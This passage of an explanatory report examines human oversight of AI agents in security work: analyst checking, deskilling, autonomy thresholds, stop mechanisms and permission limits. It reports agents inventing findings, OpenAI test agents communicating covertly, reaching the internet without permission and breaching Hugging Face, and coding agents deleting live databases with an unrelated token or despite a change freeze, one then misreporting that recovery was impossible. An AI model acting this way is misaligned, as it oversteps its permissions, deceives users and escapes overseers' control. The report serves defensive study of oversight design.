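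A screenshot shows only whether the source really contained the result. In one case, the agent reported that a computer was infected with a piece of malware. The malware was real, but the agent had found it in the reference notes attached to the alert, and nothing connected it to that computer. The analyst still closed the alert as harmless, but a genuine screenshot of a page about the malware would have made the error more convincing.

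On another alert, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from the real findings. The analyst didn't discover that the address was made up until they asked where it had come from.

Banstola and colleagues take such cases as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. The cases show that analysts could catch errors, but nobody independently re-investigated the 108 alerts, so the share of errors they caught is unknown. If nobody asked about an invented address, the records would show a successful report. Analysts sent the agent follow-up messages on only 17 of the alerts. In all seven cases where the analyst and the agent flatly disagreed, the agent suspected an attack and the analyst closed the alert as harmless. The researchers classed one of these as a clear error by the agent and the other six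 as matters of judgement. If an analyst was wrong in any of those six, the study would not have detected it.

The setting also favoured careful checking. The agent was an unofficial experiment, the managers had chosen analysts with at least six months' experience, and everyone using it had learned to investigate alerts by hand, like Bainbridge's former manual operators. The study cannot show how well analysts would supervise the agent if they had used it since their first day.

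### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who delegate work to agents practise less, think less critically and gradually lose the ability to judge what the agents produce. If so, supervisors would be losing the skills they need to catch rare, difficult errors.

The claim has several steps, and the evidence for each differs. Experiments such as Endsley and Kiris's have measured lower situation awareness and slower decisions after a failure. Studies have also documented shortcuts that people take when they use AI. For example, experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The 36-programmer experiment measured how harmful the second assumption can be. All these results concern how people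 perform while working with a machine, and do not show that people are less capable when the machine is gone.

To argue that skill loss can last, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other uses of automation and AI, early evidence of weaker connections between brain regions in people who used language models to write essays, and programmers' own accounts. Writing essays is very different from supervising a security agent, and a brain measurement is not a test of skill. People's reports of feeling rusty deserve some weight, but the programmers who missed silent defects show how poorly people can judge their own performance.

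The erosion of oversight skill is therefore an inference from these findings. It is plausible, since most skills fade without practice, but agents could also free time for the harder parts of the job. One of the university analysts said that the Companion took time away from "boring procedural tasks" and left more for analysis. The same analyst later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which shows dependence on the tool but not whether the analyst could still manage without it. Experience with agents made no difference to programmers' results, but this is weak evidence either way, because heavy users may have started out more skilled than others, or less skilled.

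Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's approval. If tired or deskilled supervisors approve whatever output is confident and easy to skim, training could make agents' output more confident and easier to skim, which would make supervision even worse. This is a hypothesis about how two known tendencies might combine, and the paper does not measure the whole loop.

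One could argue against the wider claim that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search engine result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate what a search engine returns, while an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. These are reasons why adaptation may be harder, but not why it would fail. The programmers did adapt after one round of feedback, at least for the next three tasks. In most workplaces, though, nobody tells supervisors about the errors they missed until the damage appears.

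A SOC could test the claim by having its analysts investigate a set of old incidents without help, then giving the agent to half of them. Six months later, all the analysts would investigate comparable incidents, again without help. If the results of those who had used the agent fell further than the others', the SOC would have measured a loss of skill. Until someone runs this test, regular work without the agent, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend and Bainbridge proposed in 1983, is a precaution that takes modest time. An analyst who investigates one alert in ten by hand gives up a tenth of the time the agent would have saved.

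## Time: whether people can decide and intervene soon enough

An alert analyst who knows the network well may still need ten minutes to decide whether to take a payroll clerk's laptop offline, and an attack agent can do a lot in that time. Some security specialists therefore argue that defence agents should isolate machines, block connections and install patches without waiting for human approval.

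### The argument from speed

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks move faster than people can approve responses.
2. Delay adds damage.
3. Defenders should therefore stop requiring approval.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a defence runs at human speed as long as a person decides what to do, even if software gathers and sorts the evidence almost instantly. An attacker who also leaves the decisions to machines, it argues, will be faster by orders of magnitude. When Britain's NCSC announced Cyber Shield, it warned that AI can already cut the time attackers spend on reconnaissance and searching for flaws from weeks to minutes, The Record reported. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisages agents that defend networks without necessarily needing human intervention.

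The Cipher Brief article accepts human decisions for routine work and applies its argument only to networks that face a capable opponent. It also says that approval often adds delay without adding safety. One of its examples is Microsoft's "digital escort" programme, which ProPublica described in 2025. Engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems, and American escorts entered their changes, often without understanding them.

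According to the article, such reviews defeat much of the purpose of having the machine if reviewers redo its work, and lose much of their own purpose if they don't. But a good check, such as comparing two usernames, can take far less time than the work itself.

The two premises also don't support the conclusion unless approval is the step that delays the defence, the agent chooses the right response often enough, and there is no easier way to gain time. Speed also multiplies an agent's mistakes, since an agent that can isolate one laptop in a second can wrongly isolate 400 within minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a warning from Britain and four allies that problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

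### How fast attacks move

The first premise is true of some attacks. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes one that the security company CrowdStrike investigated at an Argentine healthcare organisation. The attack agent switched tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes after that, it had taken five password hashes from the domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole network. A hash is a scrambled password, which an attacker may be able to crack or reuse. The attacker behind the agent broke into at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations.

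Hardly anyone could investigate and approve a response in 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes would be enough for an analyst on duty who saw the blocked attempt, but probably not for one asleep at home. The controls that stopped the first attempt needed no approval, and firewalls have worked that way for decades. The practical question is which other actions should be allowed without approval.

Security companies often measure breakout time, the interval between an attacker's first break-in and the move to another machine. The average is now 29 minutes, according to the Greek business magazine European Business Review (*Μόλις 29 λεπτά χρειάζονται οι hackers για να κινηθούν*). Microsoft has warned that AI is cutting the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time because agents are outpacing it, but Columbus found no agreement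 on a replacement.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell defences, so they have a commercial reason to stress speed. Two other security companies that sell defences describe less change. Rapid7 reported in October 2026 that people still drove most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers were adopting agents more slowly than the technology allowed. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) concludes that AI has not fundamentally changed practical defence. Rapid7 may have seen only the start of the rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC dates from September. Even so, attackers do not always give up human approval to gain speed. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign took two to ten minutes to review an exploit before letting their agents use it.

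Patching has a longer deadline. The Cipher Brief article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use by attackers. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. Rapid7 puts the average at three days for high-severity flaws. A one-hour review would take about 1 per cent of three days, or 4 per cent of one day. A company that holds patches for a monthly meeting is far too slow by either figure, but it could stop waiting for the meeting and still review patches before installing them.

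### Where defenders lose time

Waiting for approval can delay a response only after somebody or something has noticed the attack. Almost half of ransomware victims lose data before they detect the intrusion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen*). Approval did not delay the response while that data was being stolen, because nobody had yet had a reason to request that a machine be isolated. Faster detection might have prevented the loss, and an agent needs permission to read logs for this, but not to disconnect anything.

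*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. Waiting ten minutes for a person's approval would add almost nothing to those 277 days. But a few breaches that go unnoticed for years can greatly raise the average, and the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied detected most successful attacks within a day. The IBM figures show that many organisations have bigger delays to fix first, but they are of little use for judging how much a ten-minute wait matters when an organisation detects a fast attack at once.

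The second premise, that delay adds damage, depends on the attack. If a thief is copying payroll files at a steady rate, each minute of delay exposes about the same amount of data. If malware is about to wipe a server, the first few seconds matter most, and once the disk is empty, further delay does little more harm to that server. If the thief finished copying yesterday, isolating the compromised laptop immediately will not recover the files, though it may prevent a second theft.

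*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report from CSET and the Turing Institute, therefore sets a better test than speed alone: whether defenders can act before attackers achieve their goals. The Russians were already inside Ukrainian networks when defenders detected HermeticWiper, so even an analysis completed within hours may have come too late for the first victims. The report concludes that autonomous agents are unnecessary where speed is not the limiting factor or where existing defences work.

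### What good practice would stop

A company can also gain time by preventing attacks. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) reports that the AI-assisted attacks the agency had seen were faster but not novel, and that established good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. Martin quotes the post's example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find within minutes.

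If a company deletes the key beforehand, neither a person nor a machine has to make a quick decision at 3 a.m. In the payroll case, requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from the clerk's phone, could have made the stolen password useless. These precautions weaken the claim that defenders can keep up only by removing approval.

However, many organisations have neglected these basics for years, so the advice does not protect them now. The NCSC's finding also covers only the attacks it has seen, and may already miss quieter ones. The agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

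The evidence is also changing quickly. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise. On 1 December, after the two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Patching known flaws offers less protection against a model that can find unknown ones, but the agency still advised reducing what is exposed to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. These measures can reduce the number of urgent decisions, but people have less and less time to make the rest.

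### A rule for acting at once

Suppose a defence agent suspects an attack on the server that runs a hospital's appointments. It can isolate the server at once or wait for an analyst. Which is better depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the attack is real
- L, the extra loss from waiting if it is real
- F, the cost of isolating the server wrongly
- c, the share of wrong isolations that a reviewer would stop

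If the agent acts at once, the hospital avoids L but pays for every wrong isolation, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If the agent waits, the hospital loses L whenever the attack is real, and pays only for the wrong isolations that the reviewer lets through. The expected cost of waiting is then p × L + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × F. Acting at once is cheaper when

p × L > (1 − p) × F × c

The left side is the expected loss from the delay, and the right side is the expected saving from the review.

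The table uses invented figures. The chance of a real attack is 0.3, waiting costs $50,000 if the attack is real, and a wrong isolation costs $200,000.

| Wrong isolations the reviewer stops | Expected cost of acting at once | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (c = 1) | $140,000 | $15,000 | Waiting |
| Half (c = 0.5) | $140,000 | $85,000 | Waiting |
| One in ten (c = 0.1) | $140,000 | $141,000 | Acting at once |

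Waiting for a reviewer and isolating immediately break even when the reviewer stops about 11 per cent of wrong isolations. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, a rate that would barely justify the wait. Whether a given delay is worthwhile can therefore depend on how careful the reviewer is, however fast the attack.

The last row offers little support for autonomy, though. Acting at once is $1,000 cheaper than waiting, but both choices cost about $140,000 on average because seven in ten isolations would be wrong. Better evidence would save the hospital much more than the choice between them. If two more minutes of investigation raised the chance of a real attack to 0.9, waiting for a reviewer would cost $45,000 in expected delay and even a perfect reviewer would save only $20,000, so the agent should act at once, whoever is on duty. If the investigation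 lowered the chance to 0.05, the agent should wait for any reviewer who would stop more than about 1 per cent of wrong isolations.

A faster reviewer would also change the result. Suppose the loss grows by $1,000 a minute and the $50,000 comes from waiting 50 minutes for an analyst to wake up and log in. An analyst on duty who answered in five minutes would cut the loss to $5,000, making it worthwhile again to wait for almost any reviewer. Another night analyst might cost less than the mistakes of an agent that acts alone.

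### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that reviewers never refuse a justified isolation, but they may. Suppose a reviewer refuses one in ten justified isolations, and each refusal lets an attack do $500,000 of damage. The expected loss from waiting for review rises from $15,000 to $28,500, and the reviewer now has to stop about 20 per cent of wrong isolations for the review to be worth the wait.

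It also includes only two choices. A narrower action, such as blocking one outside address while an analyst investigates, would reduce both the loss from waiting and the harm from a mistake. An isolation that the hospital can reverse in a minute has a much lower F than one that takes a day to undo.

A single cause can produce many errors at once. If a software update makes 400 laptops look infected, the agent may repeat the same mistake and wrongly isolate all of them. A hospital may cope with losing one laptop but not all 400, so the total harm would be more than 400 times the harm of one wrong isolation. Limiting how many machines the agent may isolate before it has to ask a person would help, even if each isolation passed the rule on its own.

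Attackers can also lower the chance that an alert is real by planting false signs of an intrusion. The hospital's estimate of that chance, which it based on past alerts, will then be too high.

The hospital could estimate the cost of a wrong isolation from earlier outages, and the reviewer's catch rate from planted test requests. The loss from waiting is the hardest to estimate, because the hospital would need to know what the intruder would have done in the extra minutes. The expected cost also doesn't account for who bears the loss. It treats a cancelled surgery and a stolen spreadsheet as sums of money to average, which patients might not accept.

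### Thresholds of authorisation

An organisation can let an agent act without human approval only when confidence is above a threshold, set separately for each kind of action. Lohn and colleagues recommended in 2023 that policymakers develop such thresholds, with targets for an agent's capability and trustworthiness that match the risk of the decisions it may make. These targets might vary with the situation and the threat.

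The decision rule gives a simple version. Rearranged, it says that the agent may act at once when the chance of a real attack exceeds

F × c / (L + F × c)

Suppose a reviewer stops half of wrong isolations, and waiting for the review costs $50,000 if the attack is real. If wrongly isolating a clerk's laptop costs $2,000, isolating it immediately costs less on average than waiting once the agent is more than about 2 per cent confident that the attack is real. For the appointments server, where a wrong isolation costs $200,000, that threshold is 67 per cent. It falls to 17 per cent if the agent sees signs of wiping malware and waiting would cost $500,000. These thresholds work only if the agent's stated confidence is accurate, which its owner would have to test on past alerts.

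Mohsin and colleagues propose a scheme for SOCs with five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous. Each level has a corresponding role for the analyst and trust threshold for the task. The right level depends on how complex the task is, how critical the affected business is, and how much the decision requires trusting the AI.

The researchers illustrated the scheme with a simulated SOC that included firewalls and intrusion detection. Their assistant, the AI-Avatar, was a version of ChatGPT they had adapted for security work, and it helped analysts detect threats, sort alerts and respond. They report significant gains in efficiency, better coordination of responses and less work for analysts.

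This is some evidence that giving more of the work to AI can speed up a SOC. But the team had spent two years training the assistant with war games, event data and exercises between attackers and defenders, so it may have done better in this setting than it would on an unfamiliar network. Mistakes in a simulation also do no real harm, whereas in a working hospital, an assistant that led analysts to isolate the wrong server could make patients miss appointments. An exercise of this kind can measure the time that autonomy saves, but before a SOC can set a threshold, it also needs data from its own network on how much disruption wrong isolations cause.

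### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The organisation itself can also cause delay. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and people at OpenAI had weeks to stop the agents. The table lists the warnings and decisions that OpenAI describes in its technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
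| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of a shared server | OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July |
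| 11 to 13 July | Nothing: no alert revealed the intrusion at Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

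The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, so nobody needed to decide within seconds. The staff who investigated it correctly identified its source. They may have judged it harmless because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test can appear to be doing its job. But they had also found the agents exchanging messages through a shared server that was not meant for that purpose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

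Different people at the company also knew different parts of the problem. One team had seen the forbidden behaviour in May and the responders had seen part of it in June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not realise that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Each warning was easier to dismiss alone than with the others.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI interrupted the tests on 5 July and repaired the weaknesses it had found, but by 8 July the agents were again communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A stop gives people time to find the cause of a problem, and they lose most of that benefit if they restart the agents before finding it, so the decision to restart needs as much care as the decision to stop.

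Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which owned the agents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the next day.

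Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their review left out the decisions of 27 June and 5 July.

### How OpenAI changed its response

In June, the run continued because nobody had concluded that it had to stop. OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most severe alerts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these alerts now summon responders, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

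The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so at worst about an hour could pass between the first sign and the decision to pause. That would have been quick enough for warnings that came days or weeks ahead, but not for an attack like the one in Argentina, where the agent stole the hashes in under 18 minutes. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the people it alerts do not respond within a short time, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

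OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have summoned the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform in a different one. Summoning the team also doesn't guarantee that people will intervene. An alert reached people on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

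### What it takes to stop an agent

An alert leads to a stop only if a particular person is responsible for deciding whether to stop the system and has the authority to stop it, a rule for when to do so, and a mechanism that works.

Suppose the payroll agent starts isolating healthy laptops at 3 a.m. The night analyst, the engineer who maintains the agent and the payroll manager might notice, but each may assume that another is dealing with it. A rota that names one of them, and a deputy in case that person doesn't answer, makes clear who should respond. OpenAI's staff "advised" against stopping on 27 June, and the company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. That suggests the responsibility had not been clear enough before.

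The named person also needs to be able to act without first persuading a superior. If the analyst has to phone the head of IT, the response time includes the wait for an answer and the call itself. The analyst may also hesitate if a mistaken stop leads to a reprimand while a mistaken decision to continue usually goes unnoticed. A company could let many people stop an agent but only a few restart it. This suits tests especially well, because a mistaken pause does little more than delay the test.

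With a rule, responders know what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose pausing a test costs $10,000, and letting a real breach continue costs $10 million. Pausing is cheaper on average if the chance of a breach is above about 0.1 per cent, so responders should pause even when they think the alert is almost certainly false. Without a rule, they are likely to pause only if they think a breach is probable, which is a much higher standard. The company still has to keep false alarms rare enough for people to follow the rule. A hundred needless pauses a week would cost $1 million, and staff would soon look for ways to avoid pausing.

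The balance is different for a defence agent during an attack, because stopping it may leave the network undefended. The rule then has to name a substitute, such as handing the agent's open cases to analysts or switching to a scripted playbook. Redirecting the agent may be better than stopping it. For example, the analyst could forbid it from isolating more systems but let it continue investigating.

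The shutdown mechanism has to reach every copy of the agent. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the intrusion, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. The company is now building tools that can halt tests across the organisation by type of agent, type of work or task. Ending the agent's program may not be enough, because other software can keep using a credential that the agent has passed to it. A company that runs its own agents therefore benefits from measuring the time needed to revoke an agent's access, which Columbus lists among the possible successors to breakout time.

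An agent should not be able to reach the controls that stop it. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents read stored secrets that included credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool. A stop command that relies on a server the agent administers may fail in the emergency it was built for.

Automatic stops avoid the wait for a person. Speed is a better reason for using them than for using automatic isolation, at least in tests, where a mistaken stop does little harm. On a live network, an attacker who knew what triggered the stop could set it off and then attack while the agent was down. Before relying on any stop, automatic or manual, a company can run a drill in which an agent performs a harmless task on several machines and someone orders it to stop without warning the team beforehand. The useful measurement is the time from the first alert to the agent's last action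 on any machine, including the time spent finding the right person and getting a decision.

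## Limits on what an agent may do without asking

In bounded autonomy, an agent acts freely within limits set in advance, and software blocks any action outside them or refers it to a person. These limits can prevent some of the damage that an agent could do with a single command, too quickly for a person with a stop button to prevent it.

For each kind of action, the agent's owner decides whether the agent may take it without asking, may never take it, or has to ask first. The payroll agent might be allowed to search login records, have no access to backups, and need approval to isolate a server. Ghanem calls the permitted set an "action envelope". An accountable person defines it, and the organisation must be able to reverse any action inside it quickly enough that a mistake would be tolerable. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval. If one is too urgent to wait, the agent cannot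 take it.

A limit is stronger than an instruction because software outside the model enforces it, whatever the model concludes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 56 of the reports, the model did not follow a user's explicit instructions. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from during a long session, a problem that a better model alone would not solve.

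### What the limits consist of

Narrow permissions limit a credential to what the task needs. The payroll agent's credential, for example, might allow it to disconnect laptops but not servers, and expire at the end of the shift. Agents do not reliably request the least access they need. Anthropic describes an internal case in which its agent had to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full control of the cloud account, a mismatch that an automated check detected. A narrow credential also protects little if the agent can find a broader one in a file, so the limits must also restrict what the agent can read.

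Separating test systems from live ones lets an agent make mistakes where they do less harm. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live database despite the user's freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), it then falsely told the user that restoring the data would not work. Ghanem notes that the company responded by changing the system so that it separated development data from live data automatically, had better rollback and included a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns another agent with access to a production server.

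Spending and rate limits cap the damage an agent can do before a person checks on it. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A rule that paused the agent after 100 deletions would have saved more than 99 per cent of the files. Such a rule works even when each deletion looks reasonable, because it depends only on the number of deletions.

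A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. Many programmers rely on Git to record earlier versions of their code, but Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder that an agent can overwrite. A safer backup system copies the data using a separate credential that the agent never holds.

Staged changes take effect in steps. An agent might install a patch on ten of 400 laptops, wait an hour, and continue only if all ten still work. If any fail, a rollback restores the earlier version. The agent might instead work on a copy, which a person compares with the original before accepting the changes.

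### Ten actions, sorted by reversibility and reach

Ghanem uses five properties of an action to decide how freely an agent may take it: how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether something independent of the agent can check the result, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight because it "converts an error into a cost". The table applies the scheme to a hospital's defence agent.

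| Action | Can the hospital undo it? | Reach of a mistake | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search login records | Nothing to undo | None | Review of a sample afterwards |
| Rank alerts | Yes, at once | The SOC's queue | Review of a sample afterwards |
| Block an outside address for an hour | Yes, the block expires | One supplier or patient | Veto |
| Isolate a clerk's laptop | Yes, within a minute | One person's work | Veto, and approval after the tenth laptop |
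| Install a patch on ten laptops | Yes, with a tested rollback | Ten people's work | Veto |
| Isolate the appointments server | The server yes, missed appointments no | Hundreds of patients | Approval before action |
| Wipe an infected laptop | Only from a backup | One person's files and evidence of the attack | Approval before action |
| Send logs to an outside analyst | No | Everyone named in the logs | Approval before action |
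| Retrain its own attack detector | Partly, since missed attacks remain | The whole network | Decision by the accountable owner |
| Delete backups | No | The whole hospital | None, because the agent has no permission |

The second row is open to dispute. Ghanem lets agents rank alerts with only a review afterwards, but also reserves that level for actions whose inputs an attacker cannot shape. Attackers can shape alerts by flooding the SOC with decoys, which might push a real alert to the bottom of the list. By Ghanem's rule, ranking therefore belongs one level lower, where a supervisor can intervene and must audit a sample.

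The appointments server is a harder case, because wiper malware could destroy it while the agent waits for an answer. Ghanem's condition for isolating a live machine without approval is tested automatic restoration, which the hospital can set up and test before any attack. If it can reconnect the server in two minutes and keeps a printed list of the day's appointments, it can reasonably move isolating the server from approval to veto.

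### Who counts as an overseer

An approval step needs someone who can refuse for good reasons. Ghanem holds that an operator who approves actions must have competence, information and enough time, and that anyone who lacks these should not count as oversight. Competence here means being able to do the task without the agent.

The review is more independent if the reviewer also forms a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly encounters planted faults, does not belong to the team that runs the agent, and has a tested way to halt it. Ghanem pairs each condition with a measurement, such as the share of planted faults the reviewer catches or how long it takes to halt the agent in a drill. Some failures show up in ordinary records. For example, if tests have shown that an agent is wrong in 5 per cent of its requests and an analyst has approved all of the last 200, the analyst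 has probably let about ten mistakes through.

Most approval screens break the rule that analysts judge first, because a request to isolate a laptop reveals the agent's recommendation. A SOC could show the evidence alone, ask the analyst to choose between isolating, blocking and waiting, and then show the agent's choice. This would take longer, so it suits a few serious decisions a night better than hundreds of small ones. Ghanem sets no minimum score for any of the conditions, and treats the benefit of judging first as a hypothesis with indirect support.

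Ghanem predicts that when an agent takes many small actions, setting firm limits and auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving every action. Nobody has yet run the test Ghanem proposes. Audits find errors after they happen, so the comparison is fair only for actions the organisation can reverse.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a setup for testing changes. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

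The agent looked for a token that would let it delete a Railway volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any command on the account. The agent sent one delete command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database. Nine seconds later the data was gone, along with the backups Railway kept for that volume.

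On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, Euronews, 2026) reports the same outage. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Tom's Hardware, 2026).

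When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such statements from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, so the agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Crane's account is better evidence that instructions had failed. The rules the agent quoted matched Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's project files.

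### Which single limit would have helped

| Limit | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| A token that accepts only domain commands | Prevented the loss, because Railway would have rejected the deletion |
| No powerful tokens where the agent can read them | Prevented the loss |
| Confirmation by a person outside the agent's session | Prevented it only if that person noticed that the volume held live data |
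| A cap on the number of deletions | Nothing, since one command did all the damage |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Repaired the loss soon after someone noticed it |
| Recent backups under a separate account | Repaired the loss, except for changes since the last backup |

Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the choice was not obvious to someone creating a token. Both may be right, because the narrower tokens work only in one workspace, project or environment, and Abdelwahab does not mention any limit on which commands they accept there. Even a narrower token for the domains of PocketOS's live service might therefore have been able to delete its live database.

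If PocketOS could have had only one limit, a delay before deletion would have been better than a token restricted to domain commands. The restricted token would have prevented the loss most directly, but a delay works whichever token someone uses and whoever makes the mistake. According to the support thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer had deleted the wrong live volume with the same command eleven days earlier while trying to fix a fault. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the website's dashboard.

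Railway thus had the right limit on the route people mostly used, but not on the one the agent took. It has since extended the delay to commands sent by software. But a delay does not help if an agent overwrites or leaks data, or if it can cancel the delay.

PocketOS eventually got its data back from backups. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. But PocketOS spent a weekend not knowing that the data could be recovered. A company that has practised restoring its data from a separate backup knows in advance how long recovery will take and how much data it will lose.

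### What 290 reports of damage show

Zhong and colleagues collected reports on 13 agent products, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 cases of actual harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. Agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of the harm cases and attacks combined, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. Where the outcome was known, the loss was at least partly permanent in 40 per cent of these cases.

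In 105 of the 290 reports (36 per cent), a failure of user review contributed to the problem. The most common failure, found in 80 reports, was that no review took place because users had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31 reports, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports fall into both groups.

The model was a factor in 168 reports, and the software around it, including its safeguards, was a factor in 218. In 52 reports, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the usual delete command does not stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. Limits on what an agent can do to a file are harder to evade than lists of forbidden commands.

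These figures do not show how often agents damage files. People are more likely to write a public report when they have lost something important, and the researchers do not know how many sessions ended without harm. An AI agent did much of the labelling, and the researchers reviewed its labels by hand.

As a remedy, the team built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It records a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it. Nobody can undo an agent's reading a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens a sensitive file that no rule covers.

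In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, and YoloFS left them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked for less input. The tests were small, and a person must still spot the change that matters in the final review. YoloFS covers only files on the user's machine, so it could not have delayed the deletion at Railway, though it might have blocked the agent from reading the token.

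### Whether users' own rules prevent overreach

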